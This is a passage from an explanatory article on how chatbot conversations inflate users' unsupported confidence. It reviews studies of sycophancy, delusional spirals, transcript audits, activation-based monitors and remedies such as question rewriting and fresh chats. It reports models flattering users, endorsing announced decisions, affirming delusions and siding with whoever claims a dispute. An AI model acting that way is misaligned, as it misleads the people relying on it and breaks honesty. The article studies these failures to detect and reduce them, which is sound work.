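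People can also go wrong by refusing to defer to a chatbot. One student in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had a program that was overfitting, meaning it had learned the quirks of its training data too closely. The chatbot correctly identified the problem, but the student dismissed the diagnosis because the program used only six features, and then rated the chatbot as unreliable for making it.

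But a model's 95% comes from questions that have known answers and include the information needed to reach them. Deferring also worked well for the people who judged news partly because Rani and colleagues had tested their system on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025) distinguishes factual questions, such as which country grew the most rice, from open-ended ones with hidden assumptions, such as how to approach "my difficult coworker". The open-ended questions have no known answer to check against, and the chatbot has only the user's word that the coworker is difficult.

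Suppose the coworker also describes the quarrel to the same chatbot, and it tells each person that the other is mostly to blame. At least one of those answers is wrong, so a chatbot that does this every time can't be right more than half the time, however well it does on exams.

One argument for deferring to a chatbot is that friends and therapists also usually hear only one side, and people still benefit from their advice. A chatbot may also have much more information than the user about how such situations generally turn out. That would justify adopting the chatbot's probability, but not going above it. If the redesign is to blame in 55% of cases that fit the manager's description, a perfectly calibrated chatbot with only that description would estimate 55%, and a manager who deferred to it completely would stay at 55%.

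Deference also makes sense only if the answer does not depend on what the user hopes to hear. In Parikh's test, models said yes to the plain question 48% of the time, and about 72% of the time after the user announced a decision. The test covered both options in every choice, so the yes rates for the two options after an announced decision added up to about 144%. If the models had endorsed only the better option, the total could not have exceeded 100%.

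A user can therefore reasonably defer to a chatbot more on some parts of an answer than on others. The manager could reasonably have taken the chatbot's word that customers who can't find a pause button sometimes cancel instead, but not its word that this company's customers had done so.

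## Signs that confidence has outrun the evidence

Users can reread the transcript of a conversation with a chatbot to check whether confidence in an idea grew without added support. The table lists seven signs that suggest it did, with an invented example of each. In every example, no new evidence entered the conversation between the earlier line and the later one.

| Sign | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
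| A guess returns as a fact | "Your sister may have felt left out." | "Since your sister felt left out, start with an apology." |
| Hedges vanish | "The letter is probably from about 1890." | "The letter dates from 1890." |
| Rivals drop out | "The noise could be the belt, the bearing or a loose shield." | "Worn bearings like yours get louder in the cold." |
| A rephrasing counts as new support | "Your boss avoids conflict." | "Your boss's dislike of arguments is further evidence of this." |
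| The chatbot's summary becomes a source | "To sum up, customers seem to care most about price." | "As the summary shows, price matters most." |
| A coined name becomes a discovery | "We could call this 'Sunday fade'." | "Sunday fade explains your weak Mondays." |
| The importance grows | "This might improve your running log." | "This could change how athletes train." |

A guess often comes to be treated as fact without anyone asserting it. The advice about the apology assumes the sister felt left out, but the assumption is easy to miss because it follows the word "since." An auditor should read subordinate clauses as carefully as bold claims. Even if the sister did feel left out, the wording would still be unjustified. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), which collects claims worded more strongly than the passages they cite, tells its annotators to judge only whether the passage supports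 a claim, not whether the claim is true.

A summary can leave out the doubts in the original. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this with models that answer questions from web pages. In each of 100 invented scenarios, several pages repeated a claim that came from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the sourcing correctly in 97 scenarios. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label of the sourcing to the summary cut that number to three.

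GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never called the claim established when they read the original pages. But a long conversation involves many handoffs of this kind, because each reply builds on earlier text in which guesses are seldom labeled.

In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, one person asked a chatbot for mind-blowing insights, and it came up with "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. A coined name makes an idea easier to discuss, but it also makes the idea look like something other people have studied.

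### The transcript audit

These signs show where to look. To judge how much they matter, an auditor lists every claim that the conclusion depends on, then records who first made it, how the user and the AI treated it at each turn, and what evidence came from outside the conversation. For the manager who blamed a redesign for rising cancellations, three of the ten turns in the audit might look like this.

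| Claim | First made by | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 10 | Evidence that entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations rose from 40 to 52 a week | Manager | Fact | Fact | Fact | The manager's report of the totals |
| The redesign caused the rise | Manager | Question | Assumption | Fact | None |
| Customers leave because they can't find the pause button | Chatbot | Explanation | Named concept | Basis of a plan | The button moved, but nothing showed why customers left |
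| The problem costs 624 customers a year | Both | Absent | Calculation | Reason to act | None beyond the weekly totals |
| Something else caused the rise | Nobody | Absent | Absent | Absent | None |

The last row is easy to forget because it lists a rival interpretation that does not appear in the transcript. The "first made by" column shows that the manager suggested the redesign, so the chatbot's later references to it are not a second opinion.

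Some researchers want chatbots themselves to keep a similar record. *Clarification Is Not Correction* argues that an assistant should track which assumptions are still tentative, which it has confirmed and which it must discard. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes software that tags each claim with a confidence level and a source: the model's training, a retrieved document, an inference, or something the user said in that session. Its rules forbid stating an inferred claim without qualification.

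A reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Helpfulness vs Epistemic Reliability in LLMs*, proposes an audit similar to the one above. It classes a premise that the conversation merely repeats as "conversation inertia, not evidence". It also warns that checking whether an answer is faithful to its context, a standard test, can mislead in a long chat because the context includes the model's own earlier guesses.

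### Comparing the rise with the evidence

The next step is to work out how much evidence the rise in confidence required. This takes the person's confidence at the start and at the end, converted to odds:

odds = confidence ÷ (1 − confidence)

odds at the start = 0.55 ÷ 0.45 = 1.22

odds at the end = 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9

likelihood ratio needed = 9 ÷ 1.22 = 7.4

To justify going from 55% to 90% confidence, the manager needed evidence about 7.4 times as likely if the redesign caused the rise as if something else did. Three independent findings, each twice as likely if the redesign was the cause, would have been just enough (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

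The auditor then gives each item in the evidence column a likelihood ratio and multiplies the ratios, counting repeated items once. The auditor leaves out the weekly totals because the manager already knew them when starting at 55%. The pause-button explanation, the name and the 624 each get a ratio of 1, since none of them favours the redesign over the alternatives. The product is 1, so the conversation provided no evidence to justify the rise, and the manager should have stayed at 55%.

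Even if the explanation were 1.5 times as likely to sound plausible when true as when false, the manager could only have raised their confidence to 65%. The remaining 4.9-fold increase in the odds would still have no evidence to support it.

Even if the spreadsheet had shown that the rise started after the launch, that finding would have had a ratio of about 1.9, enough to justify only 70% confidence. To reach 90%, the manager would have needed a second finding that was about four times as likely if the redesign theory were true as if it were false, perhaps that cancellations by phone had stayed flat.

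These figures depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. If the manager's two confidence ratings are each off by five points, the ratio needed could be as low as 3.8 (from 60% to 85%) or as high as 19 (from 50% to 95%). The conclusion about the manager still holds, because even 3.8 is far above 1. It wouldn't hold for a rise from 55% to 65%, because errors of five points could mean that confidence hadn't risen at all. People who rate their starting confidence only after the conversation may also misremember it.

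### Automatic measures of drift

Researchers have automated parts of this audit, but nobody appears to have published a tool that tracks the certainty of each claim across a user's conversation with a chatbot and compares it with the evidence.

The simplest way to measure expressed confidence is to count words that signal certainty or doubt. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) scored discussions between models, round by round, using a list of 65 expressions of certainty, such as "definitely" and "must", and 70 hedges, such as "perhaps" and "I guess". Such lists ignore meaning, so "You must check the weekly figures" would count as certain, although it is the advice the manager needed. They can also miss less obvious hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead had a language model pick out hedges, including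 phrases like "is what comes to mind".

Cautious wording can also remain after the user and the AI have begun to treat a claim as settled. In one of the three conversations described in the forum thread's opening post, GPT often used cautious language while it turned a speculative teaching method into technical plans and contract terms. Three conversations are weak evidence, but this one shows how counting hedging words could miss growing confidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier work on hedging does not separate real uncertainty from hesitancy that is only for show.

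Other systems track the status of claims, although they were built for conversations between people. *TRACE* (2025) sorts what people say during a group task into open questions, evidence and accepted facts. It tracks open questions fairly well but is poor at telling evidence from accepted facts, the distinction that matters most when auditing for drift. People's assent can also be ambiguous. In an example from *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (2024), one participant's "yeah, I suppose" is enough to make "red = blue" part of what the group accepts.

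Finding the moment when a line of reasoning goes wrong is harder still. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used five categories to classify the points at which five models began to give way under user pressure. Agreement on the categories was only fair to moderate (kappa between 0.28 and 0.48).

#### Information or just more turns?

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more confident because they have learned something or only because the conversation has grown longer. Four open models played guessing games in which successive hints narrowed down a city or an object. Some versions replaced the latest hint with filler, such as an exchange confirming that a hint was valid.

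In the city game, the probability the models assigned to their answer being true rose by 14 points on average after a real hint, but it also rose by nearly 6 after filler. It worked better to ask whether the hints so far were enough to make that answer the only correct one. Llama 3.1 70B's score on this question rose from 14% to 28% after a real hint and fell to 3% after filler. But the method was not always reliable, as Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 13 points after real hints in the same game.

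Most of the manager's conversation was filler in this sense, because it added text but no information about the cause. But a measure of the chatbot's confidence doesn't measure the manager's, which can rise while the chatbot's stays level. Some measures of the chatbot's confidence are also a poor guide to its accuracy. Tran cites work in which the probability a model assigned to its wording rose even as it switched to a wrong answer.

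The most direct way to measure a person's confidence is to ask for it repeatedly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped, 44 moved by only about 4 points on average. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then went part of the way back.

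Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would not have shown that pattern. The pattern also suggests that auditors should examine the first few turns closely, although people may respond differently to a chatbot that agrees with them.

#### Structural drift in communication loops

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) measures how strongly messages influence each other, without judging whether any claim is true. It treats a conversation as a loop in which each message draws a reply that shapes the next message.

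One measure, communication closure, tests whether what a system returns at one turn is what it receives at the next. This could expose software that drops or distorts messages between turns. In the logs studied, closure held automatically because each log contained only one copy of every message.

Their other measure asks how much a speaker's message helps to predict what comes back:

ε = 1 − H(next message received | last message received, message sent) ÷ H(next message received | last message received)

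H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, and the bar means "given". If knowing the last message received leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one, and also knowing the message sent reduces that to 0.9 bits, ε is 0.1. To calculate this, the researchers sorted each speaker's messages into two to four groups by similarity of meaning and measured uncertainty about which group would come next.

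The study used 58 conversations between one of its authors and various chatbots, eight conversations between two models, and 2,171 games in which two people talked about photographs. In a check on ten sets of readings from the conversations involving models, replacing each message with one from another turn typically cut ε by 87% to 92%, so the measure does respond to which message drew which reply.

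Influence was balanced between two people. Of the 143 games with usable readings for both speakers, 74 leaned one way and 69 the other. But in 20 of the 24 usable conversations between the author and the chatbots, the author's messages shaped the chatbot's replies more than the replies shaped the author's next message.

That fits the evidence that chatbots follow their users, but supports it only weakly. One person took part in all 58 conversations, 22 of the 24 usable ones came from a single platform, and the comparison was exploratory. Hafez and colleagues say they have not produced a validated detector. They had no conversations with a known moment of drift, so they could not measure how often the method would miss drift or raise a false alarm.

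They also use "drift" to mean something other than a rise in unsupported confidence. They point out that a system can remain structurally coherent while doing the wrong task. The manager's conversation might look healthy, since every reply followed neatly from the last message. At ten turns, it is also too short for their method, which needs at least 25.

### Which signs predict anything

Researchers have tested two of the seven signs, or something close to them, as predictors in real conversations. The first is growing importance. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that claims of grand significance predicted longer conversations, even after controlling for how far along each conversation was.

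The second sign is that a claim first treated as doubtful is later treated as fact. Mehta and colleagues found that messages endorsing a delusion predicted more such messages, and that the chatbot's influence on its own messages was still detectable 17 replies later.

Both results come from almost the same 19 people, all of whom had delusions, and neither shows whether anyone's confidence exceeded the evidence. Mehta and colleagues say their method is unfit for screening or automated enforcement, and the earlier paper recommends its tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for a person to review.

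The evidence for vanishing rival interpretations, repeated support and summaries used as sources comes from tests of how models behave. Researchers have also counted hedges in discussions between models, but none of this work tested whether these signs predict drift in users. Only observation supports the coined name as a sign, along with the warning patterns that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest users watch for, such as repeated rephrasing and escalating certainty.

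### False alarms

Good collaboration produces many of the same signs. People who work on a problem together coin names, stop repeating caveats they both know, and drop ideas they have ruled out. In the picture game studied by Jones and colleagues, human pairs became more accurate as they shortened their descriptions to a few words. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, who define drift broadly, stress that it is not always harmful, since repeated interaction can also help people learn.

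False alarms would be a serious problem for any automatic drift detector. Suppose one flags 80% of conversations with drift and 20% of those without. If one conversation in ten involves drift, 1,000 conversations would produce 80 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only 31% would be correct. If drift affects one conversation in a thousand, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

An auditor who sees only that one side objected and the other gave way cannot tell whether the final answer is right. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) presents excerpts from discussions between students and a language model in which similar patterns of challenge and deference led to different results. The excerpts are illustrations the researchers selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

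It is better to ask whether anyone looked for evidence against the idea. Suppose a programmer and a chatbot investigate a data job that fails every night. They suspect that a backup program is locking the database, name the fault "midnight lock", stop mentioning memory problems and drop the word "maybe". The programmer's confidence rises from 55% to 90%. On the surface, this conversation looks like the manager's.

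On the fourth turn, however, the programmer ran the job at noon, when the backup program was idle. Another failure would have counted heavily against the lock theory, but the job finished normally. If that result had a 95% chance if the theory was right and a 10% chance if it was wrong, its likelihood ratio is 9.5, more than the 7.4 needed to justify the rise in confidence.

The search must be able to turn up evidence against the idea. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for more than 50 reality checks, so simply counting checks would make that conversation look unusually careful. The programmer's test differed because its result depended on the database, regardless of what the chatbot had said before.

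Asking whether a grounding check took place separates drift from productive work, because drift by definition involves no such check. Nobody has yet tested how reliably readers can answer this question from a transcript. If the transcript shows no check, the reader still has to ask the user, who may have checked the interpretation against a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

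## What interrupts the drift, and how well it works

An audit finds drift only after it has happened, perhaps after the manager has sent the note to the design team. Other remedies act earlier, by changing the model's input, the interface, the user's habits or the model's training. Most tests of these remedies measured only how much a model agreed with its user, so nobody yet knows how much drift the remedies prevent.

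### Changing what the model reads

Models agree more readily with statements than with questions, so one remedy is to turn a statement into a question before the model answers it. Dubois and colleagues tested two versions of this. In the one-step version, the model restated the user's message as a question and then answered it. In the two-step version, a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question, so the model that answered never saw the statement. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" became "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?"

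Both versions worked better than telling the model to reply "without being sycophantic". The researchers' estimates imply that this instruction cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given point on their sycophancy scale by 46%, compared with 62% for one-step rewriting and 81% for two-step rewriting. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut the odds by about 21%.

The relative reductions are large, but scores were fairly low to begin with, with a median of 1 out of a possible 15. The test also used single messages about debatable matters, and Dubois and colleagues say they did not check whether rewriting keeps factual answers accurate.

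Rewriting the manager's messages as questions would probably have done little. The first message was already a question, and in the later ones the manager requested things such as the annual cost of lost-pause churn. Rewriting that request as "How much does lost-pause churn cost in a year?" still assumes the redesign is to blame. A useful rewriter would have to identify that assumption and ask about it instead.

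An instruction not to be sycophantic is easier to add, but it can make a model uncertain about questions it had answered correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave three models questions together with a user's wrong belief. The instruction reduced the rate at which correct answers turned wrong by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without extended reasoning, it also made them uncertain about roughly a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly despite the user's belief. This happened far less often with Qwen, and extended reasoning made it less common in all three models.

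#### Repeating the reminder

Periodic grounding is an intervention that recurs during a long conversation, because an instruction given only at the start might wear off. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested it in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a pilot study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They invented nine users and ran three 12-turn conversations for each: one with periodic grounding, one that gave the chatbot a safety-minded persona once, and one with no intervention. Two OpenAI models then scored how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

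Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the one-time persona, with a difference of 0.03 points (confidence interval from 0.20 in favour of periodic grounding to 0.18 against it). Repetition probably helps little, if at all, in conversations of this length.

The judges may also have been able to tell which type of conversation they were scoring. The researchers removed the intervention prompts before scoring, but a simple classifier could still identify the type from the chatbot's replies 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. The remedy has "grounding" in its name, but the scores show only that the chatbot endorsed less, not that anybody compared a belief with evidence.

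The timing of the reminder may matter more. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) intervened in simulated conversations after the models had begun to validate the user. Luthra told the models to be honest, told them that their engagement had made the user more confident, or had them assess their own behaviour. Each intervention led the models to disagree openly, but they affirmed the user's claims again within a few turns after the user returned to the original topic.

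The same models correctly criticised the same claims when given them in isolation, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier validation outweighs a brief correction, which would fit the finding by Mehta and colleagues that chatbots' replies strongly predict their own later ones. Luthra has not tested this explanation, and most tests of the interventions used small samples and a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Still, a manager who got the chatbot to acknowledge on the fifth turn that the price change might be to blame should not expect its reply on the eighth to take that into account.

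### Showing where a figure came from

Chatbots that analyse data often report a figure without making clear what it measures. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses records of website visits and stores each step, with its result, in a table. When it writes a reply, it links every figure to the table cells it came from, and a user who hovers over the figure sees the steps without reading any code.

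Suppose the chatbot says that 31.3% of South African mobile shoppers give up between basket and checkout. The linked source shows that 67.3% put something in the basket and 36% reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all visitors. As a share of those with something in their basket, it would be about 47%. A manager could easily read the chatbot's sentence either way.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people who worked with data. Participants rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw the statements with links, a third saw them with program code, and a third saw them with neither. In the first experiment, every statement was correct, and the average ratings were 2.55 with links, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. In the second, four statements were wrong. For example, one described shoppers aged 45 to 70 using figures for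 all ages. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

| What participants saw | Rating of correct statements | Rating of incorrect statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Neither | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |

People who saw only the statements rated the false ones slightly higher than the true ones. The links appeared to work much better, but the experiment's design favored them. It imitated a system that had already checked the statements, and it marked each error in red, both in the statement and in the panel of steps. The code had no such marks. The result therefore shows that people believe a red warning, but not whether they would find an error by reading the steps.

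That gap in the evidence matters because links also made people more trusting. The first experiment contained no false statements, so it can't show whether unmarked links would have made false ones more believable too. Participants only gave ratings, and Law and colleagues caution that a person who correctly doubts a claim may still not know what to do about it.

A link on the figure 624 would have shown the manager that it was 12 multiplied by 52. A link on the rise from 40 to 52 might have opened the weekly table and exposed the error at once, if the chatbot had had the file. But the claim that the redesign caused the rise has no cell to link to, and readers may trust it partly because the figures around it are linked.

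### Showing the model's internal state

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests displaying information about the model instead of the data. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers prompted a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to behave sycophantically and then honestly, and calculated the difference, v, between its average activations in the two cases. v is a direction that represents sycophancy. They did the same for five other traits, including empathy and toxicity.

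When a user sends a message, the software takes the activations just before the reply begins, a, and calculates

score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

This measures how far the activations extend in the direction of v, as a multiple of v's length. A round chart shows the rescaled scores for all the traits, and a panel below it tracks one trait's score through the conversation.

In the study, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations with a model and rated its traits after each one. Their calibration error was the typical distance between their ratings and the model's average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation, and the error averaged 0.64 for an ordinary assistant and 0.69 for a role-playing character. In the second, people who saw a display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people who didn't. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller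 with a display that updated after every message than with a fixed one. Both effects are small to medium by the usual standards in psychology.

By the end, people without a display rated their ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale, although their predictions had not become more accurate. People with a display showed no such increase in their ratings.

However, the study treats the display's own scores as the truth, so it is unsurprising that people who have seen the scores give ratings closer to them. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the maximum rating for empathy, while the display's empathy score was below zero on every turn. The study counts this as a large error by the participant, but the chatbot's replies were friendly, so the display may have been wrong instead.

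The sycophancy score also hardly rose when it was checked before the study. Messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised it by only 0.06, while messages designed to bring out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66. Even a perfect measure of sycophancy would show the manager only that the chatbot was inclined to agree, not whether the redesign was to blame.

### Habits for the user

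Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose that users learn a few simple routines and tie each one to a recognisable moment. They identify four such moments, which they call metacognitive intervention points (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). They present no test of the proposal.

| Intervention point | Cue | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | You are about to use AI for something with consequences | Decide whether it is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner; if the decision will affect the real world, consult an independent source |
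| Growing confidence | You feel very sure, or a reply seems unusually smooth | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style, and compare your reactions |
| Drift over days or weeks | You keep rephrasing the same question, or your weekly review is due | Ask for alternatives and for reasons the framing might mislead, or stop |
| Acting | You are about to act on the conclusion | Make one independent check in proportion to the stakes; delay if they are high |

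Asking for the same content in another style is a useful test. If the manager found the pause-button theory less convincing in three plain sentences than in a polished explanation, some of the confidence must have come from the prose. But this request, like the request for a counterargument, brings in no evidence from outside the conversation. Only the independent source and the independent check are grounding checks.

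Some cues are also easier to use than others. Starting and acting are events, so people can notice them, for example when they are about to send a note, without being suspicious. "You feel very sure" is harder to use as a cue, because a person who has drifted feels sure for what seem to be good reasons. In the smart-lock experiment by Zheng and colleagues, even people who were vaguely suspicious rarely rejected a faulty answer. A check just before acting is probably the most useful of these routines, because it can still stop the action. People still need such habits if they have used corrective chatbots, since the people studied by Rani and colleagues gained no lasting skill from using them.

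### A fresh conversation, a second model, an outside expert

The independent check could be a new chat, another company's chatbot or a person. These differ greatly in how independent they are of the original conversation.

A new chat starts without anything said in the first one. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how much difference this can make. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and gave models both sides' full accounts, changing only which side the user claimed as their own. Claiming a side multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would support it by about 11,000 (averaged on a logarithmic scale), and the effect on a small Qwen model was even larger.

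When GPT-4.1 was told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured whichever side the user had not claimed, by a factor of about 380. When it was told to ignore which side the user had claimed, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

The researchers then relabelled the parties with random letters, such as "Person D", and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the same model. The copy could not favour the user because it did not know who the user was. Once shown the copy's verdict, the original model usually adopted it, though GPT-4.1 did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). A person who reads the answer directly in a new chat does not depend on the original model to accept it.

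Telling a model to ignore what it has read is a poor substitute for starting a new chat. In a parallel test on race and gender, researchers gave models a version of the text without those details but left the original above it. The models' answers were further from those of a copy that had never seen the details than when the researchers gave no instruction at all.

The new chat still has the same user as the old one and a model with the same training. Suppose the manager tries to be neutral and writes, "Cancellations rose from 40 to 52 a week after we redesigned the account page. What could explain this?" The message doesn't name a cause, but the word "after" wrongly implies that the rise began after the redesign, an error the weekly figures would expose. A better message would give the two totals, list everything the company had changed that season, and ask which records would distinguish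 the possible causes. The manager should also switch off stored memory, which may carry parts of the old conversation into the new chat.

A second company's model has been trained differently, though probably on much of the same public text and with similar rewards for pleasing people. Like the first model, it doesn't have the dates. Even if the two models' errors didn't overlap at all, their agreement would be weak evidence if both endorsed most false theories. For example, if each model endorsed 90% of true theories and 80% of false ones, and their errors were completely independent, two endorsements would justify raising the manager's confidence only from 55% to 61%.

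The manager should also write a short, neutral question rather than paste in the old conversation. This takes more work, but it is a better test because the second model won't have the old conversation as context.

A colleague in finance can open the company's records and look for something the manager never mentioned, while both chatbots have only the manager's description. But the colleague can lose this independence if the manager first sends the chatbot's plan, including "lost-pause churn" and the 624, because the colleague then starts from the same selected account, much as Allan Brooks's friend did. It would be better to ask "when did cancellations start to rise?" and send the plan later. A junior colleague may also hesitate to contradict a manager, so the question should be one that the records can answer.

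### What developers have changed

Researchers were trying to train sycophancy out of models before it became a public concern. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that some further training on artificial examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to repeat a user's opinion, including wrong opinions about simple addition. The method worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims the model could not judge. This is discouraging for interpretation, where the model often lacks the facts it would need to disagree.

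In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. A document that Parikh cites records the withdrawal and describes a training reward designed to reduce sycophancy. Such a reward can counteract the sycophancy that raters' approval usually encourages.

Later models behave better in some of the most harmful conversations. The table shows how often three kinds of sycophancy appeared in the replies Moore and colleagues collected for DelusionEval.

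| Who wrote the reply | Praise or encouragement | Claims of grand significance | Dismissal of counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 97.9% | 81.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 45.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 54.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 49.1% | 6.9% |

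Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, praise fell by less than a third, while claims of grand significance fell by 85% and dismissals of counter-evidence almost disappeared. The larger reductions were probably in the behaviors that matter more, since Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts increased people's certainty in their views more than compliments did. The comparison can't show which change in training produced the improvement, and newer models have since replaced both.

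Other tests also find large differences between developers. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 73% to 81% of open models' supportive replies in conversations with delusional users also confirmed a delusion or helped with something harmful, compared with under 5% for the two proprietary models. 404 Media reported that Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while the newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to calm the situation.

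*Lost in Delusion* also separated accepting a user's premises from offering emotional support. In delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises correlated with worse safety scores (−0.44). In conversations with users who were distressed but not delusional, they correlated with slightly better scores (0.26). Making a model more argumentative with all users would therefore help delusional users at the expense of those who are only distressed.

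Long conversations remain a weakness. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did worse on delusions and did less to discourage violence when its context included more of the earlier conversation. They warn that real products, which add memory and other context, may do worse than their test suggests.

Developers could also watch for spirals as they happen. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the warning signs are detectable in at least one extreme case. Researchers at Stanford propose measuring models' tendency towards delusional spirals before release and adding filters that raise an alarm during use (Stanford University, 2026). They acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle, because a filter has to read the conversation. They also want lawmakers to set standards for flagging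 sensitive conversations and clear rules for what happens when a user shows signs of violence or self-harm.

None of this would help the manager, because the conversation would not set off any alarm, nor should it. Requiring the AI to be more truthful would not be enough either. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, truthful bots and warned users made spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

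### What the remedies cost

A chatbot that disagrees more will sometimes disagree with people who are right. The clearest example is GPT-4.1 turning against its own users, and a less obvious one is that some correct answers became uncertain. Dubois and colleagues add that automatic rewriting could subtly change a user's meaning, or produce evasive replies when someone needs clear guidance. They suggest letting people opt out when they want reassurance, which seems sensible for someone who is grieving but less so for someone with a theory about cancellations.

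Many users also like agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models were nearly 50% more sycophantic than people, and that users preferred and trusted the sycophantic replies. A company that makes its chatbot more critical may lose customers to one that doesn't. The incentive to keep chatbots agreeable may be weaker for well-defined decisions, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot.

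Checks can also become stock phrases. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest giving a chatbot a standing instruction to play devil's advocate, so the user doesn't have to remember to ask. But every reply may then end with a paragraph of objections that the user learns to skip. If "other factors may also be involved" appears in replies about 95% of true theories and 95% of false ones, its likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader can ignore it without losing any information. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues want researchers to test whether such interventions lose their effect with repeated use.

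A request for a particular fact should stay effective longer with repeated use. The answer to "In which week did cancellations begin to rise?" depends on the company's records, and a chatbot without those records can only ask for them or guess.
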